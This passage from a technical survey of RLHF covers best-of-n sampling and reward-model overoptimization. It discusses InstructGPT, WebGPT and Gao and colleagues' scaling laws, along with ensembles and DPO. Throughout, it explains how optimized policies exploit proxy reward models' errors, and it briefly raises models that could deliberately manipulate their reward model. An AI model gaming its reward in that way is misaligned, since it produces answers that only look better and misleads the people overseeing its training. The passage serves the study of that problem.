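Their remedy was to keep training on ordinary text at the same time. Each update combined a PPO step with a step that made passages from GPT-3's pretraining data more probable, which added a third term to the RLHF objective:

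γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

with γ set to 27.8. Training used eight pretraining passages for each answer the policy generated, which roughly doubled the training time. InstructGPT is the version trained this way. It recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and most of the loss on DROP and translation, and it passed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, while labellers liked its answers about as much as before. The repair was incomplete, though. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score still fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2.

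A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight, β, to 2 for the 1.3B model, a hundred times its usual value, the regressions remained and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty constrains only the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so its behaviour on other text can still drift. A small penalty did improve human ratings, which were best at a β of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

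Training the 1.3B model for longer than 256,000 generated answers did not help either. When the researchers doubled that number, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2, which had started above GPT-3's, fell slightly below them.

### SFT and preference training since 2025

Developers now begin preference training from much stronger SFT models, and recent work suggests that comparisons can still improve such a model when more imitation does not. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, continued SFT on a model that had already undergone it, using answers written by Qwen3-32B. Every evaluation score fell. The developers then paired the same answers with worse ones from a far smaller Qwen3 model and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). This brought strong gains in mathematics and code, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards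 after DPO gave the best results overall.

The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better in each of those pairs, and no person judged them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for learning from contrasts but provides little evidence about human feedback. Its gains are also in benchmark scores, which cannot be converted into a win rate like InstructGPT's 73% over its SFT model.

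The source of regressions may also have changed. In 2022, reinforcement learning caused most of the drop in scores on SQuADv2 and translation. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied SFT and reinforcement learning separately to the same base model, using mathematics problems. SFT lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged. But this experiment rewarded correct mathematics instead of predicted human preference, so it does not show that RLHF no longer causes regressions.

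Results also depend on the method. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on training a small model for statistics, reports only minor gains from using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO after SFT, and better gains from DPO.

How well developers tune SFT affects the results of the next stage. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered the learning rate during SFT, kept every DPO setting the same, and got better models after DPO. A gain credited to preference training may therefore partly reflect the quality of its starting point. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) saw little change in human ratings after PPO when they varied the number of SFT passes and the share of pretraining text. However, their main comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the SFT model that InstructGPT beat 73% of the time was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations,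 while reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model trained for only two.

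## WebGPT: choosing among 64 answers beat reinforcement learning

The InstructGPT evaluations measured how much reinforcement learning improved an SFT model, but not whether using the same reward model to choose among several answers would have helped more. WebGPT (Nakano et al., 2021) had already compared the two methods on a web-browsing version of GPT-3 by asking people which answers they preferred. Choosing the best of 64 answers raised the log-odds of being preferred more than twice as much as reinforcement learning did, but each answer took about 64 times the compute.

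### The task and the data

Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One was how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. At each step, the model received a text summary of the question, the current web page and its past actions. It replied with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After at most 100 commands, it wrote a long answer citing the passages it had quoted. Labellers could use these references to check whether a source supported each claim, instead of researching the topic themselves.

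A pretrained model cannot use these commands without training, so contractors first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of browsing, which took around 15 minutes each. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers, at around 10 minutes per pair. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data. The researchers trained the final reward models on 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

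Training on the demonstrations produced the SFT model, which served as the baseline and as the starting point for both PPO and best-of-64.

### What people preferred

These are the human results for the 175B model.

| Comparison | Win rate | Lead in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-64 against the SFT model | 68% | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning against the SFT model | 58% | 0.32 |
| Best-of-64 against the human demonstrators | 56% | 0.24 |
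| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% | 0.80 |

If log-odds are additive, best-of-64 would beat the reinforcement learning model about 61% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone.

The win over the demonstrators matters because the SFT model learned by imitating them. Subtracting 0.75 from 0.24 in log-odds suggests that a single SFT answer would have beaten a demonstrator's only about 37% of the time, and that selection raised this to 56%. Nakano and colleagues took the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, since imitation alone would not normally get past 50%. They allowed that an imitator could do so by making fewer random mistakes than the people it copies.

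WebGPT puts less weight on the Reddit result. New contractors with minimal instructions compared the answers after the model's citations were removed, but the model's answers still differed in style from the Reddit ones, and many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies.

The two methods were not compared at equal compute, but a rough calculation puts their gains on the same scale. The best of 64 answers should lie about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and best-of-64 gained 0.75 in log-odds. If gains are proportional, reinforcement learning's lead of 0.32 corresponds to 1.0 standard deviation, the expected gain from best-of-4. Reinforcement learning was therefore worth roughly four samples but required generating only one. Nakano and colleagues likewise concluded that it provided some benefit when inference-time compute was limited.

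### Why 68% and not 98.5%

With a perfect scorer and a perfect judge, best-of-64 would win 98.5% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the human judges. WebGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the better answer often loses. If one standard deviation of quality is worth one reward point, as in the earlier table, labellers this noisy would prefer a perfectly chosen answer 87% of the time.

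Errors in the reward model's scores can explain the rest. Under the same assumption, and if scores and quality are normally distributed, a 68% win rate implies a correlation of only about 0.4 between the score and true quality among answers to the same question.

The 64 answers may instead have been nearly equally good. If their quality had a standard deviation of a third of a reward point, a perfect scorer would also reach only 68%. But two labellers comparing such answers would then agree only about 52% of the time, barely more than chance. Labellers actually agreed 73% of the time, which makes scorer error the likelier explanation for much of the gap. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they were comparing answers from a mixture of models, which probably differed more than 64 answers from one model.

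### Why sampling won

Nakano and colleagues offered several possible reasons but did not run experiments to separate them.

The simplest explanation for why best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning is that it makes 64 attempts. On this task, extra attempts also bring in extra information, because the model has to choose a search query before the results are available. Best-of-64 can visit many more websites and then judge the results with hindsight. Even a perfectly trained policy that browses once has to commit to one path. This advantage would be smaller on a task with no browsing, such as summarizing a text already in the prompt.

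The reward model's training data also favoured best-of-n. Most of the compared answers came from SFT models, with or without best-of-n. Best-of-64 picks only from answers the SFT model wrote, so the reward model was scoring answers similar to those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning can move the policy towards answers unlike any in the comparisons, where the reward model's errors are more likely to go uncorrected. The WebGPT paper reports a result that fits this explanation. A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted human preference well, but the paper limits that finding to policies not trained with reinforcement learning.

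The 175B reinforcement learning run stopped at about 12 nats of KL divergence from the SFT model, summed over a whole browsing session, while best-of-64 moves at most 3.17 nats. Reinforcement learning therefore moved the model almost four times as far for less than half the gain, so much of that change did not improve the answers in ways that people noticed.

Reinforcement learning also has settings that need tuning, such as the step size, while best-of-n has almost none. More tuning of PPO might have narrowed the gap.

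WebGPT also tuned the baseline, using human evaluations and reward-model scores to choose the number of SFT passes and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. This alone "closed much of the gap" originally seen between the SFT model and reinforcement learning. If the baseline had been carelessly tuned, reinforcement learning would have appeared to produce improvements that a better temperature could provide without it. The 58% measured against the tuned baseline is a fairer estimate of what reinforcement learning added.

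WebGPT suggests that combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n added so little because both methods exploit the same reward model, and so the same errors. Reinforcement learning also makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from.

### What each doubling bought

Human comparisons were too slow and noisy to measure small differences, so Nakano and colleagues used the second reward model instead of people in their scaling experiments. As with the translation metrics, the model that chose the winning answers would have overrated them, whereas the second model made partly different errors.

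They also avoided generating a fresh set of 64 answers for every estimate. Instead they drew N answers once, sorted them from worst to best by the first model's score, and averaged over every possible group of n. The answer ranked i from the bottom wins a fraction

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

of those groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and groups of two, for example, the top answer wins three of the six groups, the next wins two, the next wins one and the worst wins none. Weighting the second model's scores by these fractions gives the expected quality of best-of-n, and one set of answers serves for every n up to N. The estimate matched human preference well up to n = 64. The researchers expected it to become too optimistic for large enough n, as selection began to exploit errors that the two reward models shared.

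The next table shows the measured effect of each doubling. The costs are estimates based on average labelling times. The last row is best-of-64's lead in human comparisons divided by six, the number of doublings from 1 answer to 64.

| What is doubled | Gain | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 0.13 reward points | About 1,500 hours of labelling, once |
| Policy parameters | 0.09 reward points | Twice the compute to generate each answer |
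| Comparisons | 1.8 points of reward-model accuracy | About 2,700 hours of labelling, once |
| Reward-model parameters | 0.4 points of reward-model accuracy | Twice the compute to score each answer |
| Answers sampled, average from 1 to 64 | 0.13 in log-odds | Twice the compute for each question |

A gain of 0.13 reward points raises a win rate from 50% to only about 53%. At that rate, matching best-of-64's lead by adding demonstrations alone would take nearly six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations. Matching it with a larger policy would take more than eight doublings, or a model over 300 times the size. Both estimates extend the trends far beyond the tested range, and the researchers described the trends for model size as noisy.

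With a fixed compute budget for answering, a developer can use a larger model or sample more answers from a smaller one. Nakano and colleagues varied both, with a reward model the same size as the policy, and found three compute-efficient combinations: 4 answers from a 760M model, 16 from a 13B model and 64 from the 175B model. Sixteen answers from the 13B model take slightly more compute than one from the 175B model, so they must have scored higher for the combination to be efficient.

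The researchers advised using some sampling, "but not too much". The average in the table's last row doesn't show how quickly the returns to sampling fall. If the gain follows the expected best of n draws, going from one answer to two adds about 0.18 points, while going from 32 to 64 adds about 0.09. The latter gain is no larger than the gain from doubling the policy's parameters, which takes a similar amount of compute. Beyond that point, a larger model is a better use of compute, if one exists.

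Another reason to limit n is that larger values can amplify a scorer's errors. To address this, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the quality of best-of-n for many values of n from one shared pool of samples, and proposes two rules for choosing n. A developer can take the n with the highest estimated quality, or the n with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over the original model. The second rule is more cautious and guards against picking an n that only looks better by chance. The rules selected effective values of n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

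### Moving the gain into the weights

Best-of-64 would be much more useful if a model could learn to produce answers of the same quality on the first try. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes this kind of fine-tuning as doing the search during training instead of for every input.

In theory, nothing prevents it on ordinary writing tasks. Let q(y) be the share of the SFT model's answers that score no higher than answer y. If exact repeats are rare, best-of-n gives y the probability

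π_n(y) ≈ n · π_SFT(y) · q(y)^(n−1)

With n = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as probable as before, and one at the 90th percentile becomes about one-twelfth as probable. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2025) points out that the resulting distribution has the same form as the RLHF optimum, where the reward is log q(y), the logarithm of the answer's percentile rank, and the KL penalty has weight β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-64 is therefore what reinforcement learning would ideally produce from the same reward model if it used the logarithm of the rank instead of the raw score and a KL penalty weight of 1/63.

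Best-of-n is also a good target. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proves that at any given KL divergence from the original model, no policy can beat best-of-n's win rate against that model by as much as one percentage point. The proof assumes that the scorer measures quality correctly, so it gives no guarantee when the scorer is wrong.

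The obvious way to reach the target is to sample many answers and fine-tune on the winners. Gui and colleagues tried this with a 2.8B model and found only marginal improvement. Their own method, BoNBoN, also learns from the losers. It draws eight answers to each prompt, takes the best and the worst, and trains the model to widen the gap between their log-probabilities by the amount that best-of-n would on average:

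(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is about 18 nats. Training on the gap alone can make both answers less probable, as long as the worse one falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN prevents this by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers.

On a dialogue task, a BoNBoN model won about 85% of comparisons with the original model, while best-of-8 sampling would in theory win 89%. Measured in log-odds, BoNBoN kept about five sixths of the best-of-8 gain while generating one answer instead of eight. Other preference-training methods reached similar win rates only with much longer answers, in some cases nearly twice the original length. The same reward model picked the training examples and judged the comparisons, so the result measures how well the model learned to produce answers that this reward model scores highly.

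In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test, with a larger reward model reserved for evaluation. They used PPO with a rank-based reward to train a 2.8B model to imitate best-of-100 when summarizing Reddit posts. Best-of-100 sampling itself had the highest win rate at every temperature. The distilled model came closest, recovering part of the gain. It clearly beat standard PPO at low temperatures and roughly equalled it at high ones. BoNBoN was competitive only at low temperatures.

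A large n is hard to distil directly, because raising the estimate of an answer's rank to the power n − 1 magnifies small errors. Sessa and colleagues instead distil best-of-2 repeatedly. Picking the better of two answers from a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so six perfect rounds would give best-of-64. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, repeatedly trains the policy towards the best-of-2 of a slowly updated copy of itself. In their summarization experiments, the reward kept rising with the repeated method, but levelled off when they distilled a fixed n, and did so sooner for smaller n.

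Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with standard RLHF on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.4% with standard RLHF to 54.2% with J-BOND, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 26.6% to 31.2%. The two methods were much closer in preference tests, where Google's Gemini model compared their answers with those of three rival models. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, J-BOND's average scores were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. Sessa and colleagues report using J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 and RecurrentGemma models.

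These experiments suggest that distillation can recover much of best-of-n's gain in reward model score while generating only one answer per prompt. None of them repeated WebGPT's comparison, in which people judged the answers, and none involved browsing. When browsing, a distilled model would still see the results of only one session, while best-of-64 chooses among answers from 64 sessions.

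## The 2022 experiment that measured when optimizing a reward model backfires

WebGPT's researchers expected best-of-n to start exploiting the reward model's errors once n was large enough. Gao and colleagues measured where that happens. They pushed both best-of-n and reinforcement learning far past the point where answers stopped improving, and found that two short formulas describe how answer quality rises and then falls. Their results quantify Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

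### A reward model in place of people

Fitting such a curve takes a very large number of human comparisons, because the differences are small and each point needs its own estimate. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6B reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held out 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

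The researchers then used either best-of-n or PPO to optimize a 1.2B policy, already fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations, against each proxy. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. The optimization used only the proxy's scores, but the researchers could check the gold score at any point. They rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one and set the starting policy's average to zero, so a gain of 1 means one standard deviation.

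One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a 12M proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.90, to an answer about a tornado with a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

### The two laws and their peaks

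Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward, R, fits

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. In the first law, the benefit a·d grows in proportion to distance and the damage b·d² grows with its square, so the damage eventually wins. The slope is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at

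d = a/2b, with a gain of a²/4b

(One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak lies at

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·e^(a/b − 1)

The next table works through the best-of-n law with invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL, in nats | d | Gain in gold reward |
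| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad, so a developer who doesn't know where it is loses fairly little by stopping early. Best-of-n reaches its maximum gain at 147 answers, but sixteen answers give 90% of that gain. In general, stopping at half the peak distance keeps 75% of the maximum gain under the best-of-n law and 85% under the reinforcement learning law. At twice the peak distance, the best-of-n gain falls to zero, while reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its maximum. With these coefficients, however, best-of-n would need about 24 million answers to get that far.

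Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The gold scores followed the prediction. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is somewhat weaker. The law also extrapolated well when fitted to the early part of each run, but the researchers had already seen the later data when they chose its form. It cannot hold near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

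### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, all proxies shared the same value of a, and only b fell as proxies grew. A small fall in b makes the peak much higher, because b is in the exponent of the formula for the peak gain. With a = 0.6, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak gain from 1.01 to 1.48.

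More comparisons also helped, though the constants followed no such clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than random guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Proxies reached a loss of 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

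The size of the policy mattered less. A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. They warn that the laws may not hold for models that can do this.

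The KL penalty acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the gold score was the same as without a penalty while the proxy score was higher. The penalty therefore widened the gap between apparent and true quality. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their PPO settings. The result is compatible with InstructGPT's better human ratings under a small penalty, because stopping earlier helps any run that would otherwise train past its peak quality.

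### Why the two methods need different yardsticks

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a much higher KL. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's policy. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

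A policy can also change in ways that affect neither reward, such as switching between two equally good phrasings, and these changes still increase KL. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized. When they also compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a lower gold score than best-of-n for a given proxy score, but reached a higher peak.

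WebGPT's finding that best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning is compatible with this. WebGPT compared one setting of each method, not each method's peak, and its browsing task gave extra attempts an advantage. The later theoretical dispute about best-of-n starts from the fact that the best n for a task depends on the scorer's errors.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy reward is true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Then among answers with a given proxy reward,

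expected quality = proxy reward × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If quality and error vary equally, an answer with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other half of the apparent gain is luck. This fraction is the same at every proxy reward, so harder selection always finds better answers on average. This kind of error, which Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart, reduces a and leaves b at zero.

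The decline occurs only if the proxy's errors get worse as optimization proceeds. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimized answers stop resembling those in the proxy's training data, which they call extremal Goodhart. For example, if the longer answer was usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. Optimization then keeps lengthening answers after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies presumably have fewer such errors, which would explain why b fell as proxy size increased.

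In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined a different possibility, that the errors are independent of quality but heavy-tailed. Extreme values are rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, but their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, nearly all of the very highest scores come from enormous errors. They proved that as the required score rises in this case, the average quality of the answers that pass falls back to that of the original model.

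A KL penalty gives no protection in that case. Suppose the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If the errors are above a million, they need to appear only once in 100,000 answers to raise the average reward by at least 10, and the KL divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average reward by at most about 0.55 standard deviations. The proof shows that such policies exist, though training may not find them.

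Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, and neither seemed to have this problem. The rewards for text written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, and those for random tokens gave no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases.

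They conclude that the proxy's errors in the 2022 experiment probably depended on the quality of the answer. A case adapted from their paper shows how such errors can cause a decline in quality without heavy tails. In this case, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the average quality of answers falls from 0.74 among those scoring above 1 to 0.57 among those above 2 and 0.34 among those above 3. As the threshold rises, ordinary answers with lucky errors increasingly outnumber excellent ones.

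### A gold model is not a person

The obvious objection to the experiment is that no human judged any of the answers. From 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy picked one about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so it counted as an improvement, though few people would consider it one.

Human data show the same rise and fall, however. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labellers liked them less while the reward model predicted further gains, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

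The simulation may understate the problem. The gold and proxy models both came from the GPT-3 family, so they probably shared some errors, and optimization that exploited a shared error would have looked like progress. The labels also had no noise. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated human annotators with language models, found strong overoptimization with real annotators. Its simulation reproduced this well only after the developers mixed different simulated annotators and flipped some labels at random. Noisy labels probably make a worse reward model, which optimization can exploit sooner.

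The curve therefore seems to have the same shape with human raters, but a developer cannot use the 2022 fits to calculate how many nats are safe with a new reward model and real raters. The experiment also defined quality by the labels, so it left out cases where the raters themselves approve of a bad answer.

### Retraining the reward model and using several at once

If the proxy fails on answers unlike its training data, a natural remedy is to collect comparisons on the new answers and train it again. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that the distances add up, and that a and b stay the same. The total gain is then

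R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Retraining over k rounds adds b·d·log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. The gains can't continue forever, because the law breaks down at short distances. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea with another simulated gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

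Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with open models. They used a 1.4B policy, a 7B gold model trained on human preferences, and proxies of 7M to 1.3B parameters. To imitate human disagreement, they flipped 25% of the labels in some runs. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds, and the researchers combined the scores in three ways:

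| Method | Score given to an answer |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | the average of the five scores |
| Worst case | the lowest of the five scores |
| Uncertainty-weighted | the average minus λ times the variance of the scores |

For best-of-n with 44M proxies, the second and third methods showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. Compared with a single proxy, all three methods raised the final gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The plain mean still overoptimized when labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken proxy can pull up the average. With PPO, the second and third methods also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

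Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, so that the members of an ensemble could differ in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. In best-of-n summarization, they used a larger reward model to compare the results with the SFT model's summaries. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

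But the reward models in an ensemble still shared some errors. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After RLHF against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. All the reward models rewarded these changes, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that a growing ensemble cancels independent errors, but the policy it trains converges on whatever bias its members share.

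*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation an ensemble needs by replacing three separate reward models with one model that has three output layers, and got similar gold scores. Its ordinary PPO runs, with a 1.3B proxy and a 6.7B gold model, also reproduced the rise and fall in gold scores.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also affects direct preference optimization (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested each method at seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries.

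Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. When the penalty for that movement was weak, most 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B models deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B models were more robust, especially with IPO. Penalizing length did not remove the decline.

The reinforcement learning law from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

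The cause lies in what the DPO loss leaves open. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training minimizes

−log σ(β·log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β·log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

where π_ref is the starting model. As with BoNBoN, training on the difference alone can make both answers less probable, and the lost probability can go to answers that appear in no comparison. In the simplest example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimizes the loss. So does one that gives them equal, tiny probabilities and almost always chooses the third, about which the data contain no information.

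### Larger models in 2026

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They used a 4B policy to generate 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any n. Their results give a clean rule for the effect of data, which the 2022 experiment did not.

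Their rule is that the peak gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. It comes from a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation s. There, no policy with a KL divergence of K can gain more than

s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. Moving further from the starting model helps only until K reaches the limit set by the data, so the sensible KL budget grows with log M.

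The gain grows very slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the actual increase can differ.

For the 0.6B proxies, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. These data barely distinguish the two, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or to its square root. The evidence for the rule was clearer with larger proxies. The rule also held approximately when random noise changed a third of the labels, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a calculated approximation of the RLHF optimum.

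The fit is stronger evidence than the theory behind it. A real reward model is useful because it generalizes to answers that nobody compared, and the simplified model accounts for that only through p. The bound also applies only to the height of the peak, not to the decline after it. Aouad and colleagues extended the simulation to larger models in 2026, but they trained no policies and used no human judgments.

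## Is best-of-n the right way to search? A dispute of 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n can improve answers up to a point and then make them worse. This may be because the reward model is too inaccurate for any search method to do better, or because best-of-n is a poor way to use it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argued in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n is partly at fault, and proposed a replacement. Block then co-wrote a reply, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which found that best-of-n is close to the best possible method if the goal is a high win rate.

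### The case against best-of-n

Huang and colleagues consider a single prompt and a fixed model, π_ref, from which a developer can draw as many answers as the budget allows. Each answer y has a true reward r*(y) between 0 and R_max, which the developer cannot see, and a score r̂(y) from a reward model. The developer wants a high average true reward. Regret is how far a search method's average falls below that of a comparator π*, a policy with the good behaviour the developer hopes to match.

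The argument depends on two quantities. The first is the reward error:

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over answers y drawn from π_ref

The average is over the model's ordinary answers because developers train reward models on answers like these. The score for a rare answer can be badly wrong without changing ε much.

The other quantity measures coverage:

C = average of π*(y) / π_ref(y) over answers y drawn from π*

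If the comparator always gives the same answer and the model gives that answer 1% of the time, C is 100. A higher C means worse coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that for every search method, there are cases in which its regret is at least a quarter of √C · ε. More computation cannot lower this bound, because the reward model does not contain the information needed to do better.

Raising n in best-of-n has two effects. It makes a good answer more likely to be among the candidates, and it magnifies the reward model's errors. Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as probable as before, so the mean squared error among the chosen answers can be as high as n · ε², and the average error as high as √n · ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

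R_max · C / n + √n · ε

The danger in the second term is real. Suppose 1/n of the model's answers are worse than the rest, but their scores are too high by √n · ε, which is enough to rank them first. Suppose also that all other scores are exact. The mean squared error is then only ε², but n draws include at least one overrated answer about 63% of the time, and best-of-n then returns one.

With R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a regret of 0.19 at the best n, which is about 160. At n = 10,000, the regret reaches 1, the maximum. The lower limit for any method is on the order of √C · ε, or 0.03. The relative gap widens as reward models improve, because making ε 1,000 times smaller lowers that limit 1,000-fold but lowers best-of-n's worst-case regret only about 100-fold, even at the best n.

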